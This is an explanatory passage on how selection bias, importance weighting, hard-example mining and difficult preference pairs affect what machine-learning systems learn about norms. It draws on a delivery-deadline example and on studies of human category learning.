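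A list of ordinary arrival times would solve the problem, even without verdicts. The learner could apply the deadline it found in the disputes to every delivery on the list and find that 20% were late. Miller and Sarat lacked such a count, but a delivery company would probably have one in its log.

A developer who knows only that the true rate is 20% might try a correction instead. Researchers who study rare events often build unbalanced samples on purpose. King and Zeng describe a dataset of 303,814 observations, each of a pair of countries in a given year, in which only 1,042 pairs were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which can save up to 99% of the costs that depend on the number of cases. A logistic regression on such a sample overstates the chance of war, but subtracting the following amount from its constant term puts this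 right:

ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (*y*/(1 − *y*)) ]

Here τ is the share of events in the population and *y* is their share in the sample. If τ is 20% and *y* is 50%, the amount is ln 4, or about 1.39. Subtracting it from the log-odds divides the odds by four, so a chance of 50% becomes 20%.

The correction works if the sample was random within each outcome. Suppose a developer got a verdict on every delivery in a company's log, then kept all the breaches and a random quarter of the lawful deliveries. At every hour, the odds of a breach would be four times as high in the sample as in the log. Using the gradual model above, the learner would place the line (where both verdicts are equally likely) at hour 77.2, and the correction would move it back to hour 80.

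By contrast, whether a delivery got into the litigated record depended on its hour. The odds at any given hour are therefore already right, and the correction wrongly divides them by four.

| How the sample arose | Share of breaches | Line before correction | Line after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches and a random quarter of lawful deliveries | 50% | Hour 77.2 | Hour 80 |
| Deliveries from hour 70 to hour 90 only | 50% | Hour 80 | Hour 82.8 |

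Applying the correction to the disputes would move nearly 3% of all deliveries to the wrong side of the line. (If verdicts were perfectly consistent, the odds would jump from almost zero to almost infinity at the deadline, so dividing them by four would not move the line.) Both samples contain the same share of breaches, so a developer has to know how the cases were selected to decide whether to correct.

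King and Zeng warn about a similar mistake, in which a researcher compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who do not have the disease. The patients have cancer, but they also sought care, found the right specialist and took the right tests, so the researcher confuses the causes of cancer with the habits of people who see doctors. Litigants may differ from other buyers in just as many ways.

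### When the learner's rule is too simple

Selection on a recorded fact, such as the hour, is usually the least harmful kind. Statisticians call the result covariate shift, which means that the mix of situations differs between the sample and ordinary life, but the right answer in each situation stays the same. The standard reference is Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof, credited to Shimodaira, that covariate shift does not change which model is best if the learner can represent the true rule. This is because the true probabilities give the lowest average error in each situation (measured by the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened), however often that situation appears in the sample.

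The difficulty begins when the learner's rule is too simple. Suppose that perishable goods have a deadline of 72 hours, while everything else still has 80. Perishables make up 10% of deliveries but 75% of disputes, because spoiled food causes losses large enough to sue over. A learner that can set separate deadlines learns both from the disputes. One that can set only a single deadline must get some deliveries wrong. Most disputes over deliveries made between hours 72 and 80 involve breaches, so it chooses 72 and misjudges 7.2% of all deliveries. With a deadline of 80, it would have misjudged only 0.8%.

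Importance weights can correct this. The developer counts each case in proportion to

*w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)

where *q*(*x*) is how common situations of type *x* are in ordinary life and *p*(*x*) is how common they are in the sample. A dispute over perishables gets a weight of 0.10/0.75, or about 0.13, and any other dispute gets 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. In the weighted sample only a tenth of the cases concern perishables, so the single deadline moves back to 80.

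Weights also let a learner concentrate on informative examples while still accounting for ordinary ones. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford use them to correct the bias from choosing which examples to label. Their learner sets the probability of selecting each example, so it can calculate each one's weight. Someone weighting court decisions has to estimate how likely each kind of dispute was to reach a judgment, and that likelihood varies between fields of law.

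### Reweighting in neural networks

A large neural network can often fit every training example, so it doesn't have to fit some worse to fit others better. Giving some examples more weight may then make no difference. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had mostly disappeared, and networks trained with very different weights agreed about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise whether two sentences meant the same thing.

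The delivery example suggests why. Imagine a learner that sets the deadline halfway between the last lawful case, at hour 79.9, and the first breach, at hour 80.1. If the developer counts the case at 80.1 ten times, the halfway point doesn't move. Earlier mathematical work had shown that simple linear networks tend towards this kind of boundary, which depends on where the cases are but not on how much each one counts. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why the weights lose their influence.

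Byrd and Lipton could restore part of the effect of reweighting with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters. But the result then depended on the size of the penalty, which has nothing to do with how unrepresentative the sample was. Unlike reweighting alone, removing examples from the training set did change the result. A developer may therefore get more reliable results by choosing how many disputes to include than by including them all and giving each one less weight.

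Recent experiments broadly agree. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on synthetic data and photographs, again found a strong early effect that faded. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early phase more closely in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, training a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all four at a similar pace and had improved on all of them by step 70. In their mathematical model, training with or without weights reaches the same end point, and the weights change only how soon the network learns the rare classes.

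*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports a test of reweighting on a task closer to what language models do, in which a model has to work out a new, simple mathematical problem from examples in its input. Reweighting the training problems helped a little when the test problems were very different from them, and otherwise made almost no difference.

None of these experiments involved a large language model learning norms. Developers often go through fine-tuning data only a few times, so training may stop while weights on the examples still have an effect. A developer would have to test this on the particular model, because the effect also depends on the regularisation and on whether the model comes to fit every example.

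### Conduct that nobody sues over

Suppose that arriving before hour 5 also breaches the norm, because buyers are entitled to a few hours to arrange for someone to be at home. Nobody sues over early deliveries, since the inconvenience is too small. Every disputed delivery the learner sees before hour 80 is lawful, so it classifies the early ones as lawful too. It misjudges 5% of all deliveries, and would still do so after a million disputes. Even a learner that could represent two separate limits would make this error, because the record contains no evidence of a second one.

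Importance weights cannot help here, because they can make a rare kind of case count for more only if the sample contains at least one. Between hours 70 and 90, each hour contains 1% of ordinary deliveries and 5% of disputes, so every dispute gets a weight of 0.2. Because the weights are equal, the share of breaches remains 50%. Hour 3 contains 1% of ordinary deliveries but no disputes, so the formula would divide by zero.

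Experts who all make the same decision can leave similar gaps. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant before trial, no data will show whether such defendants would have returned to court. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail in settings like this, even when the data include everything the experts knew.

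A learner that chooses its own examples can also create a gap. Dasgupta imagines cases arranged along a line in four groups, which contain 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the total. From left to right, the groups are negative, positive, half negative and half positive, and positive. A small random sample will probably come entirely from the two large groups, so the learner first places its dividing line in the third group. If it then requests labels only for cases close to its current line, it never checks the second group. It settles on a line that misjudges 5% of cases, although a better one would misjudge only 2.5%. Hard-example mining is less prone to this mistake because every training example already has a label, so a neglected group would show up as errors. But it can't detect the mistake if the group is missing from the training set.

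Dasgupta's solution is to ask about any case on which the remaining plausible rules disagree, not just cases near the current favourite. This works if the true rule is among those the learner is considering. Otherwise, the learner needs some ordinary cases or a helpful critic. In the delivery example, 59 ordinary deliveries chosen at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one that came too early. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) studies a learner that can also ask someone for a counterexample to its current rule. When the conduct the learner must find lies in an unknown stretch of a line, a single counterexample can replace a long search. If someone points out that a delivery at hour 3 was a breach, the learner needs about six more questions, each halving the range between hours 3 and 70, to locate the other limit to within about an hour.

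Testing the learner on disputes it did not see in training would not reveal the gap, because those disputes also come from hours 70 to 90 and the learner would get nearly all of them right. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data available for evaluating a system often come from the same human decisions the system is supposed to improve.

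### Reasons missing from the record

The most persistent errors come from facts that affect both the verdict and whether a dispute goes to court, but are missing from the record. Suppose that some buyers tell the seller over the phone that a few hours' delay is fine. Courts accept this excuse for deliveries up to hour 85 but do not record it. Sellers who have the excuse go to court, and sellers without it settle. In the record, courts therefore appear to allow all deliveries up to hour 85. A learner sets the deadline there and misjudges nearly 5% of ordinary deliveries, because almost none of them have the excuse. Seeing more disputes would only make the learner more certain of that deadline. In Holleman's land case, N's unpopularity was a missing fact of this kind.

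An excuse can be rare in ordinary life and still dominate the disputes. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, give a formula for this kind of distortion in medical data. In terms of deliveries, it is

odds of an excuse among disputes = odds of an excuse in ordinary life × (*a*/*b*)

where *a* is the chance that a late delivery with an excuse reaches court, and *b* is the chance for one without. Suppose that one late delivery in ten has an excuse, so the odds are 1 to 9. If 90% of those reach court, compared with 2% of the rest, the odds among disputes are 5 to 1. Courts would then excuse 83% of the disputed deliveries between hours 80 and 85, while 90% of all deliveries in those hours were breaches.

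Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, when James Heckman proposed modelling the selection alongside the outcome. His method is most convincing when the researcher knows of something that affects selection but not the outcome. For deliveries, this might be the distance to the nearest courthouse, since a long trip discourages people from suing but does not make goods late. Computer scientists came to the problem through decisions such as bail. As *The Selective Labels Problem* explains, researchers learn whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases that defendant. The judge may also have noticed things that are missing from the data. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) treats the two fields as studying the same problem.

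Without further assumptions, a selected sample may only narrow the answer to a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of case has some chance of being selected. The delivery record violates the second assumption from the start, and the unrecorded excuses violate the first as well. Disputes make up 20% of deliveries and half of them are breaches, so at least 10% of deliveries are breaches and at least 10% are lawful. Even if courts never err, a cautious learner could conclude only that the true share of breaches is between 10% and 90%.

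Schubert and colleagues found a severe case of this problem in practice. They trained three models to predict the need for a stent or bypass from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), using emergency patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart examination. A model's score was the chance that it ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Among examined patients, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.77. Among patients whom doctors had not sent for testing, they scored between 0.38 and 0.48 at predicting death or another serious cardiac event within 30 days, which means they tended to rank higher-risk patients below lower-risk ones.

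The proposed explanation is that doctors rarely order the examination for someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. So among examined patients, a normal ECG tended to occur alongside other signs of disease, and the models learned to treat it as a warning. In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues calculated the best possible predictions for examined patients directly from known probabilities, and the misleading pattern still appeared, which means a larger training set would not have removed it.

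The two scores are not strictly comparable, because untested patients had no record of whether they needed a stent, and the researchers had to use later cardiac events instead. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers trained models to detect particular types of heart disease in a separate group of patients in China, all of whom had undergone the invasive examination, and then applied the models to the untested emergency patients. Models trained to detect types clearly visible on an ECG scored between 0.68 and 0.71. One trained to detect unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. All of these models were trained on a selected group, but those trained to detect disease visible on an ECG still worked outside that group.

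The legal equivalent would be to train a system on the parts of a judgment that the recorded facts can explain. For deliveries, a developer could ask courts or parties for records of the missing phone calls, or leave out the verdicts between hours 80 and 85 once someone notices that they depend on something else. That is hard to notice because the disputes are consistent with a deadline of 85 hours. A few ordinary deliveries from those hours, judged by people who know whether the buyer had agreed to wait, would expose the mistake.

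## Experiments on people and image classifiers trained with borderline examples

We could count every error in the delivery example because we had chosen the deadline ourselves. Experimenters also know the correct answers when they use photographs of known objects or baseball games that have already finished, so they can vary how many borderline examples a learner sees and check its answers. Questions about norms rarely have an answer key, which limits how far the results apply to norms.

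The main experiments on machines date from 2016 to 2023 and used image classifiers or language models much smaller than current ones. They are better evidence for general principles than for how to train a particular system today.

### How hard-example mining works

A program that finds cars in street photographs has to judge many regions of each picture, and almost all of them contain only road, sky or wall. It soon learns to reject these, and further examples of them teach it very little. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, built a remedy into the training of neural networks, although the idea of concentrating on a model's mistakes was older. In outline, hard-example mining works like this:

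1. People label a pool of examples, most of them easy.
2. The current model judges the examples, and the program calculates a loss for each one. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It is about 0.11 if *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 if *p* is 0.1.
3. The program picks the examples with the highest losses and uses only those to update the model.
4. It scores examples again with the updated model and repeats the process.

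The selection changes as the model improves. If the model mistakes vans for cars, the program keeps choosing vans until the model can tell the two apart, then chooses other examples. Shrivastava and colleagues report consistent gains on standard tests of object detection, and larger gains on bigger and more difficult datasets.

A related method keeps every example but changes how much each one counts. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, multiplied the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the right answer:

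focal loss = −(1 − *p*)^γ × ln *p*

The developer chooses γ, which controls how quickly easy examples lose their influence. With γ = 2, the numbers are as follows.

| Probability given to the right answer | Weight | Usual loss | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.303 | 1.865 |

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 easy examples with *p* at 0.9 and 10 borderline ones with *p* at 0.5. The easy examples account for 94% of the usual loss, so training mostly makes the model slightly more confident on examples it already gets right. With the focal loss, their share falls to 38%. Lin and colleagues used the focal loss to train a simple detector called RetinaNet, which was more accurate than every earlier detector, including more complicated ones that first narrow down where objects might be.

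Importance weights restore the proportions of ordinary life, whereas the focal loss deliberately moves training away from them.

### Difficult examples that turn out to be errors

An example can have a high loss because its label is wrong. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat as a dog, a good model will give the label "dog" a low probability, perhaps 0.1. This one mistake counts as much as 22 easy examples with the usual loss, and as much as about 1,770 with the focal loss. Methods that favour difficult examples therefore also favour mislabelled ones.

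*Dataset Cartography* (2020) describes a way to separate useful difficult examples from suspect ones. The method tracks the probability that a model gives to an example's label during training, then calculates the mean and standard deviation. Here are three invented examples, each with the probabilities from four passes through the data.

| Probability of the label on each pass | Mean | Standard deviation | Type |
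|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.96, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.90, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.29 | Ambiguous |
| 0.04, 0.08, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |

The method gave similar results on four datasets with RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. Ambiguous examples helped the model reach high performance, and easy ones helped the training process work. Hard-to-learn examples were often data errors. So the best training material was hard enough that the model kept changing its answer, but not so hard that it never came close to the right one.

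"Ambiguous" here describes the model's behaviour. An example can be ambiguous in this sense even if everyone would agree on the answer, and a case that people disagree about can be easy to learn if the training labels are consistent.

Sorting is harder for verdicts than for photographs, because anyone can look at a photograph and see whether it shows a cat. When a model keeps getting a court's verdict wrong, the record may contain a clerical error, or the court may have relied on something the record leaves out, as the headman probably did when he ruled against N. The verdict may also be correct and based on a consideration the model has not yet learned. A developer who deletes everything the model persistently gets wrong will delete all three kinds of verdict. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the norm and sometimes of the particular case.

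### How much data the learner already has

The value of hard examples also depends on how many examples a learner has. In many machine learning tasks, the error falls as a power of the number of training examples, *n*. If it falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, halving the error takes four times as much data. Much of the extra data is redundant, so researchers have tried discarding the least useful examples, which they call pruning.

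*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) presents a theory in which pruning the training data can make the error fall faster than any power law, perhaps even exponentially, if developers have a good way to rank examples. Image classifiers did beat the power law in experiments on three standard collections of photographs. It was best to keep the hard examples when data were plentiful and the easy ones when data were scarce.

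A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose each delivery gets one score from 0 to 100 for lateness and another for damage, and it breaches the norm if the two scores add up to more than 100. The learner is given only the fact that some straight line separates breaches from lawful deliveries, and it draws the line halfway between the cases it has seen.

If the learner is trained on two easy cases, a breach scoring 90 for lateness and 70 for damage and a lawful delivery scoring 10 and 20, the line it draws between breaches and lawful deliveries will be slightly tilted. It will misjudge about 10% of deliveries if all combinations of scores are equally common. If it is instead trained on two boundary cases, a breach scoring 60 and 41 and a lawful delivery scoring 40 and 59, it will misjudge almost half. The breach was later but less damaged, so the learner counts lateness against the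 seller and damage in the seller's favour.

With a few hundred boundary cases spread along the true line, the learner would no longer make this mistake, and it would locate the line more precisely than it could from the same number of easy cases. In the earlier delivery example, a handful of boundary cases was enough because only one fact mattered and the learner knew in which direction. Norms usually involve several considerations, and a learner has to find out roughly how each one matters before it can benefit from cases in which they nearly balance.

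The later paper *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score is generally unsuitable when a developer keeps 30% of the data or less, because performance drops significantly and such methods cannot beat the power law. This is a problem for the more optimistic theory, which predicted the greatest benefit from heavy pruning.

By the earlier rough estimate, courts dispose of only about 17 in every 1,000 grievances, far less than 30%. The comparison is loose because the litigated record can still be very large and parties do not rank disputes by a score. But the pruning experiments give no evidence that a learner can safely do without nearly all of the easy cases.

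### Driving scenes and the missing pool

Learning to drive is closer to learning social norms than learning to recognise photographs is. A driver merging into traffic has to judge when others will give way and when they will expect to go first. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), Bronstein and colleagues trained a planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path, on the most difficult tenth of their recorded scenes. It had fewer collisions than a planner trained on all of them.

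This is encouraging for training on hard cases, since most driving is uneventful and the planner evidently did not need all of it. But a collision is an unusually clear sign of failure. A car that cuts in front of others and makes them brake may never hit anything. A planner could have fewer collisions without getting better at the parts of driving that depend on courtesy, and collision counts would not measure this.

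The researchers also needed the other nine tenths to identify the most difficult tenth. Hard-example mining similarly depends on easy examples. It draws from a pool that contains them and returns to them when the model gets them wrong. This makes it a poor analogy for learning from court decisions, because the record of litigated cases has no such pool.

Suppose a developer has a company's full delivery log, with a verdict for each delivery, and uses a program to select high-loss deliveries for each training round. After several rounds on deliveries near hour 80, the model begins to treat some deliveries at hour 12 as late. Its loss on those deliveries rises, so the program selects them in the next round and training corrects the error. If the developer has only the disputes from hours 70 to 90, the model can make the same error at hour 12, but the program won't detect it because the training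 set contains no deliveries from that hour.

Mining stops selecting one kind of case once the model has mastered it, whereas parties keep bringing the same kinds of dispute. Shrivastava and Lin also had far too many easy examples, and their methods kept these from dominating training, but someone who trains a model on judgments has too few. The success of mining therefore supports giving hard cases most of the attention in a collection that also includes easy ones, but it doesn't support using hard cases alone.

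Before a language model is trained on any judgments, it is trained on a great deal of text about ordinary conduct. Most of that text can't serve as the missing pool because it comes without verdicts. A novel may describe a hundred deliveries without mentioning whether any was on time under the contract, so a program cannot check whether the model would judge them correctly. To make a pool that mining can use, a developer would have to collect ordinary situations and have people label them. These labels should be cheap, because people rarely disagree about easy cases.

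### Why clear examples can help people

People sometimes learn better when nearly all the ambiguity is removed from their training examples. In *Determinants of learning difficulty and boundary uncertainty in unidimensional category learning*, Giguère and Love (2011) reported three studies of what they called idealised training. In the first two, people learned to sort visual items into categories. Some trained on the real mixture of examples, and others on a version with less variation or more consistent feedback. In the third, people learned to predict baseball games from either actual or idealised results. In all three, people trained on idealised examples did better when tested on real ones.

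Giguère and Love (2013), in *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval*, attributed this to how people retrieve memories. When people make a judgment, they recall only a few relevant examples, and chance affects which ones. This adds error that no amount of training can remove.

Suppose that the stronger team wins 70% of games between two baseball teams. Someone who always picks the stronger team will be right 70% of the time, and nobody can do better without more information. But a person who recalls one past game at random and bets on whoever won it will pick the stronger team only 70% of the time. That person will be right in

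0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of cases. Recalling three games and going with the majority raises this to 61%. If the trainer instead changes the past results so that the stronger team always wins, every memory points the same way, and the person reaches 70%.

A program that can use all of its training examples does not have this problem. It can count 700 wins in 1,000 games and pick the stronger team every time. Giguère and Love found that idealised training helped people but not standard machine classifiers, which fits their explanation. The human result is therefore a weak argument for removing hard cases from an AI system's training data. It may apply better to a system that looks up a few past cases before each decision, since a small sample can be unrepresentative. However, a search tool picks similar cases rather than random ones.

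Idealised training also hides how often exceptions occur. People who have only seen the stronger team win will choose well but cannot know that it loses three games in ten. A system trained this way on a norm would learn the usual verdict but not how often informed people reject it. A developer who wants the system to recognise contested cases would therefore remove the evidence it needs by idealising the training data.

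Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, tried the approach on breast X-rays, which participants had to classify as normal or as showing a tumour. One group trained only on images that people in a preliminary study had found relatively easy to classify. This group classified mammograms more accurately after training, which matters because the images were real medical ones rather than patterns the experimenters had designed.

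But the benefit does not extend to every task. In *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task*, participants weighed several cues, each favouring left or right by a certain amount. Normally, choosing the side that the cues favoured overall paid off only some of the time. In the idealised version, it always paid off. Training on the idealised version did not improve learning, which is what the researchers' simulations had predicted.

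One likely reason is that idealised feedback removes information about how strong the cues are. Suppose one set of cues slightly favours the right and another overwhelmingly favours it. With ordinary feedback, a participant can notice that the right is the correct answer more often for the second set. With idealised feedback, it is always the correct answer for both, so the difference disappears. Many norms also require people to weigh considerations against one another. A judge deciding whether a broken promise was excusable may consider the reason for breaking it, the warning given and the harm done. If this explanation is correct, clear examples may be a good way to teach which side of a single line a case falls on, but a worse way to teach how much each consideration counts.

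Difficult training can also improve performance on easier tasks. In *Training on a difficult search task improves untrained easier search as well*, 110 people spent five days searching for a square with a smaller square in one particular corner, among squares with the smaller one elsewhere. Their reaction times fell by about half a second, and they missed less than half as many targets as before. They also got better at an easier search, finding a T among Ls, which they had done on the first day but not practised since, though that first session may explain part of the improvement. Searching for a shape mostly exercises vision and attention, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether difficult moral or legal cases teach people the easy ones.

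### When clear breaches become rare

The mixture of cases can also change the judgments of people who already know a concept. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested this in seven studies with students at Harvard University. In the first, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, shown one at a time, was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the other, that share stayed at 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% from dot 351 onwards.

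The first group judged dots the same way at the end as at the beginning. As blue dots became rare, the second group's concept of blue expanded to include dots they had earlier called purple.

| Study | Students | What they judged | What changed | Effect on borderline items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Dots | Blue became rare | More judged blue |
| 2 | 39 | Dots | The same, with a warning that it would happen | More judged blue |
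| 3 | 91 | Dots | The same, with some students told to be consistent and some also offered a bonus | More judged blue |
| 4 | 37 | Dots | Blue became rare gradually or suddenly | More judged blue |
| 5 | 22 | Dots | Blue became common | Fewer judged blue |
| 6 | 48 | Faces | Threatening faces became rare | More judged threatening |
| 7 | 84 | Research proposals | Unethical proposals became rare | More rejected |

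In the third study, the instruction to be consistent did not reduce the shift. Adding the chance of a $10 bonus made the shift smaller but did not remove it.

The seventh study is the most relevant to norms. Students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. For one group, a third of the proposals were unethical at first, but the share gradually fell to about 4%. These students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it cured itching and record their reaction when it caused itching instead.

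Levari and colleagues report effect sizes as coefficients in a statistical model. For the ethics study, the coefficient was 5.10 (95% confidence interval 3.09 to 7.10), so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance, but the coefficient does not translate directly into a share of changed verdicts. A later experiment, *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, reports small effects in the same direction.

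Levari and colleagues point out that there is no objectively correct answer to whether a particular dot is blue or a proposal is acceptable. They could still detect a distortion because students judged similar items differently at different times, while the comparison group did not. The same test would work for a norm with no answer key. It can show that someone's standard has changed, but not whether the earlier or later standard was better.

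The choice of proposals also limits what we can learn from the study about disagreement. The researchers had recruited 361 people to rate a larger set of proposals on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" allowed. They classed proposals with middling average ratings as ambiguous, then kept those on which raters differed least. So the ambiguous proposals were mostly boundary cases that many people found somewhat doubtful, rather than contested cases that some found fine and others outrageous. People may hold on to their views more firmly when a case touches on their convictions, but the experiment did not test this.

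### How feedback changes the effect

Research on visual search had long suggested that rarity has the opposite effect. Airport screeners and radiologists look for targets that are almost never there, and people in such tasks tend to become too reluctant to report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1–30% of trials to one with targets in 40–60%.

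In the analysis, rarity had no significant effect on how well searchers told targets from other objects. But it raised the amount of evidence they demanded before reporting a target by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. In some experiments, the share of missed targets rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

The size of this average effect is uncertain, but its direction is much more certain. Smaller studies reported more extreme effects, which may mean that researchers were more likely to publish striking results, and the team could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

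Feedback helps explain why Levari's students moved the other way. Searchers shifted more when the experimenter told them after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments with tasks like Levari's, where people sorting items along a scale expanded the rare category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. Someone who keeps hearing that "no target" was correct learns that targets are rare and becomes slow to report one. Without feedback, a long run of negative answers may instead make people wonder whether they are missing something.

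Expertise does little to keep people's standards from shifting. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested novices and experts on picking out cancerous blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues, feedback made both groups more reluctant to identify a rare cell as cancerous. Without feedback, neither group's standard shifted significantly, so the expansion that Levari found does not appear in every task.

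A medical specialist who sees only referrals sees a different mix of cases from a doctor who screens everyone, much as a judge sees a different mix of contracts from a shopkeeper. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, notes that cancer might be present in 0.5% of the images from a breast screening programme. It is much more common among images that a doctor has referred because the first screening looked suspicious. In the fifth of Levari's studies, people applied a concept more narrowly once clear instances became common. If this holds for judges, a court that mostly sees serious breaches could become too lenient about minor ones. But that study tested 22 students looking at dots, whereas judges have written rules, opposing lawyers and time to reflect.

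### Do neural networks show the same shift?

In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) tested whether a small neural network would behave like Levari's students. The network read inputs in sequence and retained some memory of earlier ones. It learned to sort numbers between 0 and 1 as low or high, with the true boundary at 0.5. The first 500 training examples came evenly from the whole range, but only 10% of the last 500 came from the upper half.

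On a balanced test, the network classified both categories equally well. On a test in which high numbers were rare, it recognised almost all the low numbers but only 61% of the high ones. It was biased towards the common category, whereas the students had expanded the rare one. Changing the network's size and memory length did not alter this pattern.

Albrecht and Spektor conclude that simple learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect. Their comparison is complicated by a difference in feedback, because the network had the correct label for every training example, while Levari's students received no feedback. People who receive feedback also become slow to recognise the rare category, so the network's result resembles theirs. The experiment does not show how a large language model would behave if it judged a long series of cases without labels.

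For a developer, the more immediate risk comes from the people who label the training data. A labeller who reviews thousands of ordinary messages with very few clear breaches is in a similar position to Levari's students, particularly if the norm is contested and nobody can give the correct answer after each message. The labeller may start to mark borderline messages as breaches, and a model trained on those labels will learn a stricter norm than the labeller began with. Expert feedback could prevent this, but it might also make labellers overlook the rare breaches that matter most.

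The search experiments suggest one possible remedy. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which searchers stayed more willing to report rare targets when short blocks with frequent targets and feedback were placed between long blocks without feedback. A developer could give labellers similar practice on cases that experts agree on. Repeating some borderline cases at the beginning and end of a labelling session would show whether the labellers' standard had changed.

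## Training experiments that vary the share of hard examples in alignment data

Since 2025, several teams have varied the amount of difficult material in the data that developers use to shape a language model's behaviour. Most of the models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but they are much closer to current systems than image classifiers are. Some teams found that difficult examples made a model worse, while others found that models learned more from them than from easy ones.

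### How preference training works

In preference training, each item consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Most of the experiments on answer quality used a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the model from before training, and gives each answer a reward:

*r*(answer) = β × ln(probability under the model / probability under the frozen copy)

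The developer chooses β, which scales the reward. The loss for a pair depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

gap = *r*(better answer) − *r*(worse answer)

loss = −ln[ 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)) ]

The expression in square brackets acts as the model's probability that the marked answer is better. Before training, both rewards are zero, so this probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 0.4 between them gives a probability of 60% and a loss of 0.51, while a gap of −0.4 gives a probability of 40% and a loss of 0.91. A loss above 0.69 on a pair the model has never seen means that training on other pairs has moved the model towards the wrong answer.

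### When difficult pairs make answers worse

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, used this held-out loss to measure difficulty. They split a dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half, and calculated its loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's scores. They also recorded the training step after which a model reliably distinguished the better answer from the worse one, which produced nearly the same ranking (a correlation of about 0.93). Models of different sizes, trained on different samples of the data, learned 300 test pairs in much the same order.

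The team then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, UltraFeedback-binarized and the smaller, cleaner Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. They used all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to difficult, or only the easiest 50% or 60%. A separate scoring model compared each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. The easy pairs worked about as well in random order as they did sorted by difficulty.

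Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easier pairs. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised the win rate on a standard test of answer quality from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral 7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama 3 8B. They summarise the gain as 9–16%, meaning percentage points. Some of the gain may come from longer answers, which Selective DPO tends to favour. After a correction for length, the gains were 12 points for Mistral and 7 for Llama.

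To find out why the difficult pairs did harm, Gao and colleagues tested three explanations on Mistral 7B with the smaller dataset:

- If the labels were wrong, reversing them should help, so they reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs.
- If the difficult pairs were so unlike the others that the model forgot what it had learned, a steady supply of other pairs should help, so they added randomly chosen pairs to every batch.
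- If the training steps were too large or too small, a different learning rate should help, so they tried higher and lower ones.

None of these changes prevented the decline. They concluded that the difficult pairs exceeded the model's capacity.

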